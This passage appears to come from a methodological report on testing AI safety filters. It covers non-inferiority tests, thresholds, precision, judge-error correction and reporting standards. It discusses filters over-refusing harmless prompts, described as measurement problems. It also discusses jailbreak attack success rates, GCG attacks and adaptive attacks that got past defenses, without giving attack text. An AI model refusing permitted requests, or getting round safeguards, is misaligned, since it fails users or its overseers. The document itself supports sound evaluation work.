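### Showing that a faster filter is no less safe

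A new filter could miss twice as many attacks as the old one even when a test finds "no significant difference in detection". Suppose a supplier wants to replace its filter with a faster one. The current filter catches 188 of 200 attacks and the faster one catches 184, with ten caught only by the current filter and six only by the faster one. The exact test gives p = 0.45, but the 95% interval for the change in the detection rate runs from −6.1 to +2.1 points, which is consistent with the miss rate doubling from 6% to 12%.

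As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out, a non-significant p-value can mean that two methods perform equally well or that the test was too small to detect a difference. Treating a non-significant result as proof that two filters are equally safe would reward suppliers for running small tests.

The supplier needs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the faster filter is worse by less than an agreed amount:

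1. Before testing, choose the largest acceptable loss of detection. This is the margin.
2. Calculate how many attacks the test needs.
3. Run both filters on the same attacks.
4. Calculate the 95% interval for the faster filter's detection rate minus the current filter's.
5. Conclude that the faster filter is non-inferior only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

If the filters are in fact equally good, the number of attacks needed for 80% power is approximately

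$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,D}{M^2}$$

where M is the margin. With a margin of 2 points and disagreement on 8% of attacks, the supplier needs about 1,570 attacks. Suppose it uses 1,600, and the current filter alone catches 66 while the faster one alone catches 62. The interval runs from −1.6 to +1.1 points. Its lower end is above −2, so the faster filter passes.

The margin needs a practical justification. For a filter that catches 96% of attacks, a loss of 2 points means 6% get through instead of 4%, a 50% increase. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia that used a margin of 8 points. The same margin would allow this filter to miss up to 12% of attacks, three times as many as it misses now.

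The supplier also has to show that the new filter is faster. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines an efficiency gain as a non-inferior result that uses less of some resource, where the 95% interval for the saving excludes zero. For a filter, that resource would be time. The supplier should run a separate non-inferiority test on false alarms. If the test includes reworded prompts, the interval has to allow for clustering. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for such data.

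A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to accept. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work. Before the test, Gringras set an acceptable margin of 2 points in either direction. One scaffold lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin.

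Averages can also hide large losses. On one of Gringras's benchmarks, another of the scaffolds lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A supplier that sells its filter for several kinds of attack should therefore set a margin for each kind and include enough attacks of that kind to test it.

Two other problems can let a worse filter pass. If the test contains only easy attacks, both filters will catch nearly all of them and look equally good. If the supplier compares each new version only with the previous one, five updates that each lose 1.5 points could all pass within a 2-point margin and together lower the detection rate by 7.5 points. Comparing every version with the same original filter prevents this accumulation.

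### Dataset size and other noise in published safety tests

Published safety tests are often too small to distinguish between systems that perform similarly. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that commonly used jailbreak datasets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Many researchers test only some of these, and the paper lists studies that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

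Larger datasets may contain less information than their size suggests. HarmfulQA has 1,920 prompts, but Beyer and colleagues describe it as highly repetitive. For example, 20 of its prompts ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful purpose.

To show how this affects a real claim, Beyer and colleagues reexamined a comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's researchers had reported that o1 was better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts from a published chart:

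| | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, out of 313 | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
| Harmless prompts answered, out of 250 | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |

The second difference is not significant, so these two public datasets don't support the full claim. The first difference depends on who labeled the answers. With human labels, the models scored 92% and 90% (p = 0.38). Beyer and colleagues still accept OpenAI's overall conclusion because it is also based on larger internal datasets. They treated the two models' results as independent samples, although both models received the same prompts, so a paired test might have given different p-values.

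Small technical choices add variation that a confidence interval doesn't include. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful prompt, against Llama-3.1-8B. The attack's success rate was 71% to 85% across five reasonable setups with a system prompt, and 47% without one. Each rate came from only 100 prompts, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a test against Llama 2, failing to account for one space at the start of the model's reply reduced GCG's success rate from 91% to 63%.

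Beyer and colleagues recommend larger datasets, but also make the case for small ones. GCG's default settings require 256,000 forward passes through the model for each prompt, which many university groups lack the compute to run on a large dataset. Small tests can also reveal large effects. Fifty attacks are plenty to show that a filter that catches 48 is better than one that catches 20. To choose between filters that catch 94% and 96%, a supplier would need about 1,560 attacks if the filters disagree on 8% of them.

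## Do the threshold, the test data and the labels support the claim?

Testing more prompts narrows the confidence interval, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen threshold, unrepresentative prompts or wrong labels. Any of these can make the supplier's 96% figure misleading.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the supplier's filter gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1 and blocks everything at or above a threshold. A larger invented test gives these results:

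| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 15% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 halves the number of missed attacks but quadruples the false alarms. If the supplier left out the false alarm rate, it could advertise 99.5% detection without improving the filter.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Reports often reduce it to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUC of 1 means every attack scores above every harmless prompt, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

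Two filters with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false alarm rate. Suppose their scores for harmless prompts follow the same bell curve, but the second filter's scores for attacks are twice as spread out as the first's and higher on average. Both can have an AUC of 0.95, yet at a false alarm rate of 1% the first catches 50% of attacks and the second 75%. The first catches more attacks only at false alarm rates above about 16%, which few services would accept.

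The supplier should publish the full curve of detection rate against false alarm rate if customers can set the threshold. If the threshold is fixed, the two rates at that threshold are enough. If a filter gives a category instead of a score, the supplier should state which categories count as blocked. For example, counting "controversial" prompts as unsafe instead of safe changes both rates.

A filter's AUC can also stay the same while its false alarm rate rises sharply. If an update adds the same amount to every score, attacks still rank above harmless prompts, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied this in probes, which read the protected model's activations and so depend on its version. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the protected model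 with an updated one.

The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. In the first nine tests, resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to its target. Probe suppliers should therefore remeasure the false alarm rate after every update to the protected model.

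### Choosing the threshold on the test set

The supplier can guarantee no false alarms on its test prompts by choosing the threshold after the test. If the highest score among its 100 harmless prompts is 0.48, a threshold of 0.49 produces no false alarms. This would work even if the filter scored prompts at random.

The filter would do worse on new prompts, blocking about 1% of harmless ones on average. A new harmless prompt is as likely as any of the original 100 to have the highest score of all 101, so the chance that it does is 1/101.

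The supplier should set the threshold on one group of prompts and measure the results on another. Shire and Kim randomly split their harmless prompts this way 1,000 times, so their results don't depend on any one split. Neither group should include prompts used to train the filter.

The report should give both the target false alarm rate and the rate measured on the second group. If the supplier sets the threshold so that it flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, the true false alarm rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. If it flags 1 of 100, the range is 0.03% to 3.6%.

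### Why most blocks can be wrong

Prevalence is the share of real traffic that is harmful. Suppose it is one request in 1,000, and the filter has a detection rate of 96% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the filter blocks 96 of them. It also blocks 1% of the 99,900 harmless requests, or 999. Only 96 of its 1,095 blocks, about 9%, are correct.

This share is the filter's precision. With prevalence π, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, it is

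$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies the formula to the same filter at different levels of prevalence.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct blocks per 100,000 requests | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,600 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 960 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 96 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

A balanced test set, with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, corresponds to the first row. A supplier that tested on one could correctly report a precision of 99%, but for a customer with one harmful request in 1,000, 91% of blocked requests would be harmless.

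Overall accuracy, the share of all prompts that a filter classifies correctly, also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Young (2025) tested ten filters in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The Llama Guard filters allowed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, their accuracy would still be 97% to 99%.

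*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models, calculates precision at a stated prevalence instead of the prevalence in its test set. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends giving precision for a plausible range of prevalences, because operators rarely know the true one. In its example, a defense that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If attacks are ten times rarer, the defense must interrupt only 0.1% of harmless interactions to keep about the same precision.

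Low precision may be acceptable if a wrong block does little harm. If a filter sends 1,095 of 100,000 requests to a slower check, that check doesn't have to run on the other 98,905. If the filter suspends the user's account instead, 999 wrong decisions could be a serious problem. The report should therefore state what happens after a block.

### What to report about the test prompts

Changing the mix of attacks can change the detection rate as much as changing the filter. Suppose a filter catches 99% of direct harmful requests but only 60% of instructions hidden in documents. If 92% of the test attacks are direct, the overall detection rate is about 96%. For a customer who faces equal numbers of direct and hidden attacks, it is about 80%. With results for each category, customers can calculate the rate for their own mix.

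| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Source of the prompts and rule for selecting them | The supplier may have left out attacks that the filter missed |
| Date of collection | The attacks may be older than the filter and already familiar to its developers |
| Categories, with counts and results for each | A high average can hide a weak category |
| Languages | An English test doesn't show how the filter handles Polish or Hindi |
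| Lengths and number of turns | The filter may miss attacks in long documents or spread over several messages |
| Exact and near duplicates | Copies of one attack look like independent evidence |
| Overlap with training data | The filter may recognize prompts it has already seen |
| Who labeled the prompts, and by what rule | Some "attacks" may be harmless |

Public datasets don't solve all of these problems. Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in common jailbreak datasets as mostly short, repetitive, single messages in English. Researchers who test only part of a dataset often explain their selection poorly or not at all. The widely used AdvBench dataset also includes questions about drugs that are illegal in only some countries.

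Some prompts labelled harmful are plainly acceptable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included questions about how adult websites' subscriptions work and how to use adult dating apps. Of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, only one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were fine. If ten of the supplier's 50 attacks were harmless, at least eight of its 48 catches would be false alarms.

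### How filters perform on new data

In Young's test, Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy of the filters. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public datasets but 33.8% on 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy was only 6.5 percentage points lower on Young's prompts than on the public ones.

Young suggests that some filters may have seen the public prompts in training. The test can't establish this, because the two sets differ in other ways. Of the new prompts, 135 were harmful, and many presented the request as research or business, which may have made them harder to detect. The public set included hundreds of ordinary harmless conversations, which are easier to classify. The study also reports 1,445 prompts, but the counts in its dataset table add up to 1,545. Chance can't explain a fall this large, though, since the 95% interval for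 33.8% of 145 prompts is about 27% to 42%.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on datasets of attacks and harmless text, about 105,000 prompts in all. One probe had an AUC of 0.996 in the usual kind of test, which trains on part of every dataset and tests on the rest. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training only on the others. A random harmless prompt therefore outscored a random attack 8.8% of the time in the second test, compared with 0.4% in the first.

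The probes had partly learned to recognize the datasets. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, such as emails from the energy company Enron. A probe can classify those emails correctly by recognizing their format, without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

The AUC of 0.912 combines scores from separately trained probes, and differences in their scales may have lowered it. But accuracy within single datasets also fell, by 1.2 to 25.4 points on the six that Fomin compared. Common remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap. The supplier should therefore test its filter on whole sources that it left out of training.

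Testing on a fixed list of prompts, even new ones, doesn't show how the filter would perform against people who adapt to it. Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defenses. The supplier should have a separate team try to beat the filter, and report those results apart from the results on fixed prompts.

### Harmless prompts that contain alarming words

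Among harmless prompts, filters are most likely to block those that resemble attacks. Gaikwad gives the example "How do I kill a process in Linux?", where "kill" means to stop a program. The profiles draft defines the over-defense rate as the false alarm rate on harmless prompts that contain such trigger words.

These prompts can cause most of the false alarms even if they are rare. Suppose 2% of harmless requests contain alarming words, and the filter blocks 30% of them and 0.4% of the others. Its overall false alarm rate is

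$$0.02 \times 30\% + 0.98 \times 0.4\% \approx 1\%$$

About 60% of the false alarms come from the 2% of requests that contain alarming words. A test with only those requests would give a false-alarm rate of 30%, and a test with only recipes and holiday plans would give 0.4%. The supplier should report both rates but calculate precision from the rate for ordinary traffic.

The prompts in an over-defense test have to be clearly harmless. Beyer and colleagues approve of "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" but object to a request for a phishing-like email, supposedly to learn the warning signs. Blocking the second may be correct, so counting it as a false alarm could overstate the filter's false-alarm rate. They also point out that over-refusal tests need only one response per prompt, so even small teams can run large ones.

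The filter causes only some of the refusals that users see. Suppose 1,000 people send harmless requests. The filter blocks 10, the model refuses 25 of the rest, and the gateway rejects 5 because of usage limits. The filter's false alarm rate is 1%, but the whole system refuses 4% of harmless requests. Gaikwad calls the second figure the false refusal rate and asks testers to attribute refusals to their source.

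The supplier also needs to run the model without the filter to find out how many refusals the filter adds. If the model alone would have refused four of the ten requests that the filter blocked, the filter added six.

### When the judge is wrong

Different judges can give very different attack success rates for the same responses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on 1,040 responses from two Llama models to one kind of attack. Across the judges and models, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human reviewer found 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

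The choice of judge could reverse the ranking of the two models. One classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation filter gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The filter flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human reviewer considered harmless, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It also missed many fake news stories because it has no category for misinformation.

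Judges that give scores have thresholds too. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as harmful but 1.3% when only a 5 did.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human reviewers labeled 6,642 responses to attacks, and four automated judges agreed with them only slightly more often than chance. The reviewers labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't show that judges are this poor on every response. Wan and colleagues' test included obvious refusals, and all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses.

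A majority vote among judges doesn't replace human labels, because on some topics the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Attacks that generate many responses give the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 50. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for such errors.

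The style of a response can also affect the verdict. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), changing only the style raised the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the supplier knows how often its judge makes mistakes, it can correct the attack success rate. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it clears. The corrected rate is

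$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 10% of responses, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. The corrected attack success rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 5.9%. Among 1,000 responses, about 59 are harmful and the judge flags 53 of them. It also wrongly flags 47 of the 941 harmless ones, so it flags 100 in total.

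Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The supplier estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of responses labeled by both people and the judge.

These estimates are uncertain, and small errors in them matter. In the example, a specificity of 98% would give a corrected rate of 9.1%, while a specificity of 91% would give 1.2%. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

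$$\frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here p is the observed rate among n responses and θ is the corrected rate. The judge has specificity q₀, estimated from m₀ harmless responses, and sensitivity q₁, estimated from m₁ harmful ones.

With 1,000 test responses and a calibration set of 100 harmless and 100 harmful responses, Lee and colleagues' full formula gives a 95% interval of 0% to 10.4% for the corrected rate of 5.9%. The ordinary interval for the uncorrected rate of 10% is narrower, at 8.3% to 12.0%, but it excludes the corrected rate. Labeling another 900 harmless responses would narrow the corrected interval to about 3.3% to 8.8%, if the judge's specificity stayed at 95%.

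Harmless responses matter most here because almost half of the judge's flags are mistakes. The best calibration set for this example would have about six harmless responses for every harmful one, according to the rule that Lee and colleagues derive.

The correction becomes unreliable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1, because the denominator approaches zero. At exactly 1, the judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about harm. The correction can also give an impossible rate. If the judge in the example flagged only 4% of responses, the corrected rate would be −1.2%. In practice, a negative result means the true rate is too low for the test to distinguish from zero.

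The judge must also make errors at the same rates in the test as in the calibration set. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) describes a judge whose sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.38 on one model's answers to biology questions but only 1.09 on another's. In a case study that included these questions, using one calibration set for both models made the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for every model, with intervals.

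Fiedler found a method called PPI++ more reliable with weak judges. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts to reduce the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this kind become biased if the calibration set has a different share of harmful responses from the test set. PPI++ is therefore a good choice if the supplier labels a random sample of its test responses. If the supplier adds extra harmful responses to the calibration set because they are rare, the Rogan-Gladen correction is safer.

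### The UK AI Security Institute's method

The UK AI Security Institute has a method for assessing the judge and the tested systems in one analysis. It uses Bayesian generalized linear models, which estimate how much each factor raises or lowers a score while accounting for the others. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe the method. A simplified version for attack success is

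$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 J + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 JS$$

Here p is the chance that a response is labeled "harmful". J is 1 if the model judge labels the response and 0 if a person does, and S is 0 for system A and 1 for system B. β₁ shows whether the judge is more or less likely than people to label system A's responses harmful. β₂ shows whether people label the two systems' responses harmful at different rates, and β₃ shows whether the difference between the judge's labels and people's labels changes between the systems.

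Suppose people label half of each system's responses harmful, while the judge labels 46% of A's and 60% of B's harmful. β₀ is zero because people label half of A's responses harmful, and β₂ is zero because they label the same share of B's. β₁ is −0.16, so the judge is slightly lenient on A. β₃ is 0.57, so the judge is much harsher on B than on A. A report that gave only the judge's verdicts would present this bias as a difference in safety.

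Dubois and colleagues extend the model to check whether judges prefer longer answers or answers from their own model family, and whether they disagree with people more on some items. The method gives a range for each effect, so a supplier can see whether its calibration set is large enough to rule out a serious bias. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how accurate real judges are. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary for general readers, advises testers to assess a judge for each task.

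### When attack success rates can be compared

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

The tests meet the first condition only if they have compatible definitions of success, sets of harmful goals and rules for the attacker, including the number of attempts. Definitions of success often differ. Wan and colleagues distinguish doing what the attacker asked from producing something that could cause harm. Their reviewer counted instructions for weapons as a success even if they wouldn't work, but counted a fake news story only if it could plausibly cause harm. An obviously absurd story would therefore be a success only under the first definition.

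Many papers don't define success themselves. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacks against language models and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others used an earlier definition or left the decision to the judge.

The second condition can fail even if both tests use the same prompts and the same judge. In the example of 46% and 60%, from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the judge is 80% accurate on both systems, but its sensitivity and specificity are 76% and 84% on system A, and 90% and 70% on system B. Applying A's error rates to both systems would correct A's result to 50% but raise B's to 73%, widening the false gap. The paper therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method.

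*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that this argument is only qualitative, because it doesn't show how much evidence a test provides or when more data would help. Some comparisons are also clear enough to hold despite these problems. Under all eight of Wan and colleagues' judges, an attack that disables a model's refusals from the inside had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than one that adds text to the prompt. The choice of judge matters most when success rates are low or close together, as they often are for systems with a safety filter.

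Judge errors could even make a filter appear to stop attacks that would have failed without it. Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 attacks, but the judge mistakes 5% of the refusals for harmful answers. The measured attack success rate is 5%. With the filter on, the system returns the same short block message to every attack, and the judge never misreads it, so the measured rate falls to zero. To avoid this error, the supplier should have people label a sample of responses from each configuration and use that sample to correct the configuration's measured rate.

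## What do existing standards require, and are they followed?

Existing standards treat detection and delay, the two halves of the supplier's claim, separately. Standards for model evaluations cover versions, repeats, intervals and judges but hardly mention delay, while those for timing model servers cover delay in detail and mostly leave out detection. Almost all of these standards are voluntary, and researchers who checked real reports against them found many required details missing.

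### What STREAM requires

AI companies usually publish their safety tests in model reports, also called system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for what these reports should disclose. The first version, from August 2025, covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

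STREAM is based on an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of its authors. Three researchers each extended the checklist separately, merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Five people also used a nearly final version to grade two model reports, which led to further wording changes.

The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

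- threat relevance (three criteria), such as which danger the test relates to and what a typical question looks like;
- test construction and scoring (nine), such as the number of questions, the origin of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers;
- model elicitation (three), which covers the model version, the active safeguards and the methods used to bring out the model's abilities;
- model performance (three), which covers scores, uncertainty and results under other conditions;
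- baseline performance (five), usually a comparison with human experts;
- interpretation of results (five), such as what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and the full point for also giving the further details required. For the model version criterion, the report must at least identify each version tested. It must also state whether that version was identical to the released one and whether it had the full set of safeguards or a reduced one. If the company tested only versions other than the released one, the full point requires an estimate of how their abilities differ from the released model's.

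At minimum, a report should state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the testers tried to get around them. To earn the full point, it must also describe how hard they tried, for example in hours, or explain why they didn't try. If refusals affected the results, the report should also state by how much, for instance by counting the questions the model refused.

STREAM's minimum requirement for uncertainty is a confidence interval with its confidence level, or another suitable measure such as a standard error. To earn the full point, a report must also state the number of runs. STREAM sets no minimum number of runs, and evaluators can choose the type of interval.

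That freedom leaves a gap. In STREAM's sample text, ten runs give a mean score of 47.3% and a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Another sample gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the spread between runs, the runs alone would give an interval of

$$47.3 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{8.2}{\sqrt{10}}$$

or 42.2% to 52.4%, which is almost the same. The sample interval would then cover repeats of these questions but not the choice of questions. A company could copy this format and earn the full point without showing how its model would perform on similar questions.

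STREAM grades disclosure, not the quality of the test, so a well-described bad test can get full marks. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a company that uses a public benchmark gets no credit for details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

STREAM treats a safety filter as a condition of the test, because an active filter can hide what a model can do. Testers who want to measure dangerous abilities therefore often switch filters off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, states that OpenAI's biological-risk filters were disabled during the assessment. The supplier, by contrast, wants to measure the filter itself. STREAM is still useful here because one of its criteria calls for results under different conditions, including different safeguards, or a statement that the company ran no such tests. For the supplier, that means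 reporting the attack success rate with the filter on and off.

### How three company reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They graded each benchmark separately, and some criteria did not apply to every benchmark.

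The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Together, the best examples of each practice from any of the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but fully met only 8.

None of the reports met the other seven. The most notable omissions were sample questions, full details of how testers brought out the model's abilities, and what results would have led to a different conclusion.

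The reports also differed in other details. All three companies used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labeled confidence intervals for it. It was also the only one to leave out the human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to Gemini's results, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The original chart compared Gemini only with its predecessors, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts.

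The three graders all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree with some of their scores. For most benchmarks, two of them graded independently before all three discussed the results, and they invited the companies to object. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so the scores probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

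All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores show what companies disclosed without the standard, not whether they have followed it since. No later grading appears to be public.

### Missing settings in a larger collection

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined far more results in much less depth. They built a system that combines evaluation results from 30 organizations with information about the models and benchmarks. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

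Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature, the prompt template or the maximum answer length. Where both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and the developers none. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields complete.

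Outside checks were also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether a gap comes from the prompt, the model version or an error.

These percentages describe a database that Reuel and colleagues filled largely by automatic extraction. The database may lack settings that developers published elsewhere, so the percentages may overstate how much developers withhold. They do show how little a reader can find in one place. The database also consists mainly of general benchmarks, so it gives no direct estimate for safety filters.

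Evaluation Cards also break a score down by source, benchmark, subset and metric. For example, the breakdown shows that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on one part of a 500-question version of that benchmark. A supplier that reports "96% on a public jailbreak set" should likewise name the version, the subset and the rule for counting a jailbreak as detected.

### What official bodies recommend, and what is binding

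NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as offering voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. By then, its AI standards center had released another draft, on studies of how much AI systems improve people's performance. NIST is accepting comments on that draft until 22 February 2027, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

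According to Princeton University's comment on AI 800-2, the draft covers the number of trials per question, statistical uncertainty and the need to limit claims to what the evidence supports. It also suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual questions as well as averages, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft treats the number of trials as a balance between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers would make repeated trials a basic requirement.

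AI 800-2 also influenced international guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. NIST (2026) reports that the Network's members reached a preliminary consensus, which reflected much of NIST's own work, after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the Network finished its first guidance document in July 2026.

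The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically scored tests. It tells them to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, and whether safeguards were on. It also tells them to run several trials per question, report uncertainty, and check a model judge against human labels on a representative sample.

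The document covers tests of what models can do. It explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, even automated refusal tests, so a supplier can't claim that it applies to a filter evaluation as a whole. Many of its practices transfer easily, but its suggested split of test questions does not suit a small test. The Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to tune the setup and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. A supplier with 50 attacks would have only 10 to 15 left for the final result. Even if the filter caught all 15, its true miss rate could be as high as 18%. The Network does say that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

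Canada's innovation department, ISED, has written a shorter note for a wider range of evaluators. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that every evaluator disclose at least five things:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to represent;
- the method;
- the model or system tested, with its version and settings;
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty;
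- any conflicts of interest.

If a model acts as judge, the evaluator should also report the judge's version and prompt, and how much people checked its decisions. ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. The interval in its example, 74% to 89% for 83 correct answers out of 100, matches the Wilson method. ISED also links to a report template from NIST's AI standards center, but warns that templates need to stay flexible.

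According to the Network, an appendix to the safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the test supports its conclusion under the conditions tested, and external validity means that the result holds in real use. A latency test on an idle server could be internally valid without being externally valid.

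Only the EU's rules are backed by law, and only for some companies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models whether or not they sign the Code. Following the Code is one way to show compliance. The requirement would not normally apply to a company that sells only a small safety filter.

STREAM, the NIST draft, the Network's guidance and ISED's note are all voluntary, but MLPerf's rules bind companies that enter its tests. A customer can require a supplier to follow any of these documents by writing it into a contract, and for most safety filters that is the most likely way one would become binding.

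### Which standards cover which items

The table compares guidance on evaluations with guidance on timing model servers. The Internet-Drafts are Gaikwad's proposals on serving language models, and VERSIO-AI is Gringras and Salahshoor's checklist on model versions and settings. The table leaves out the EU Code, whose aims are too general to assign to single items, and Evaluation Cards, which collect published results.

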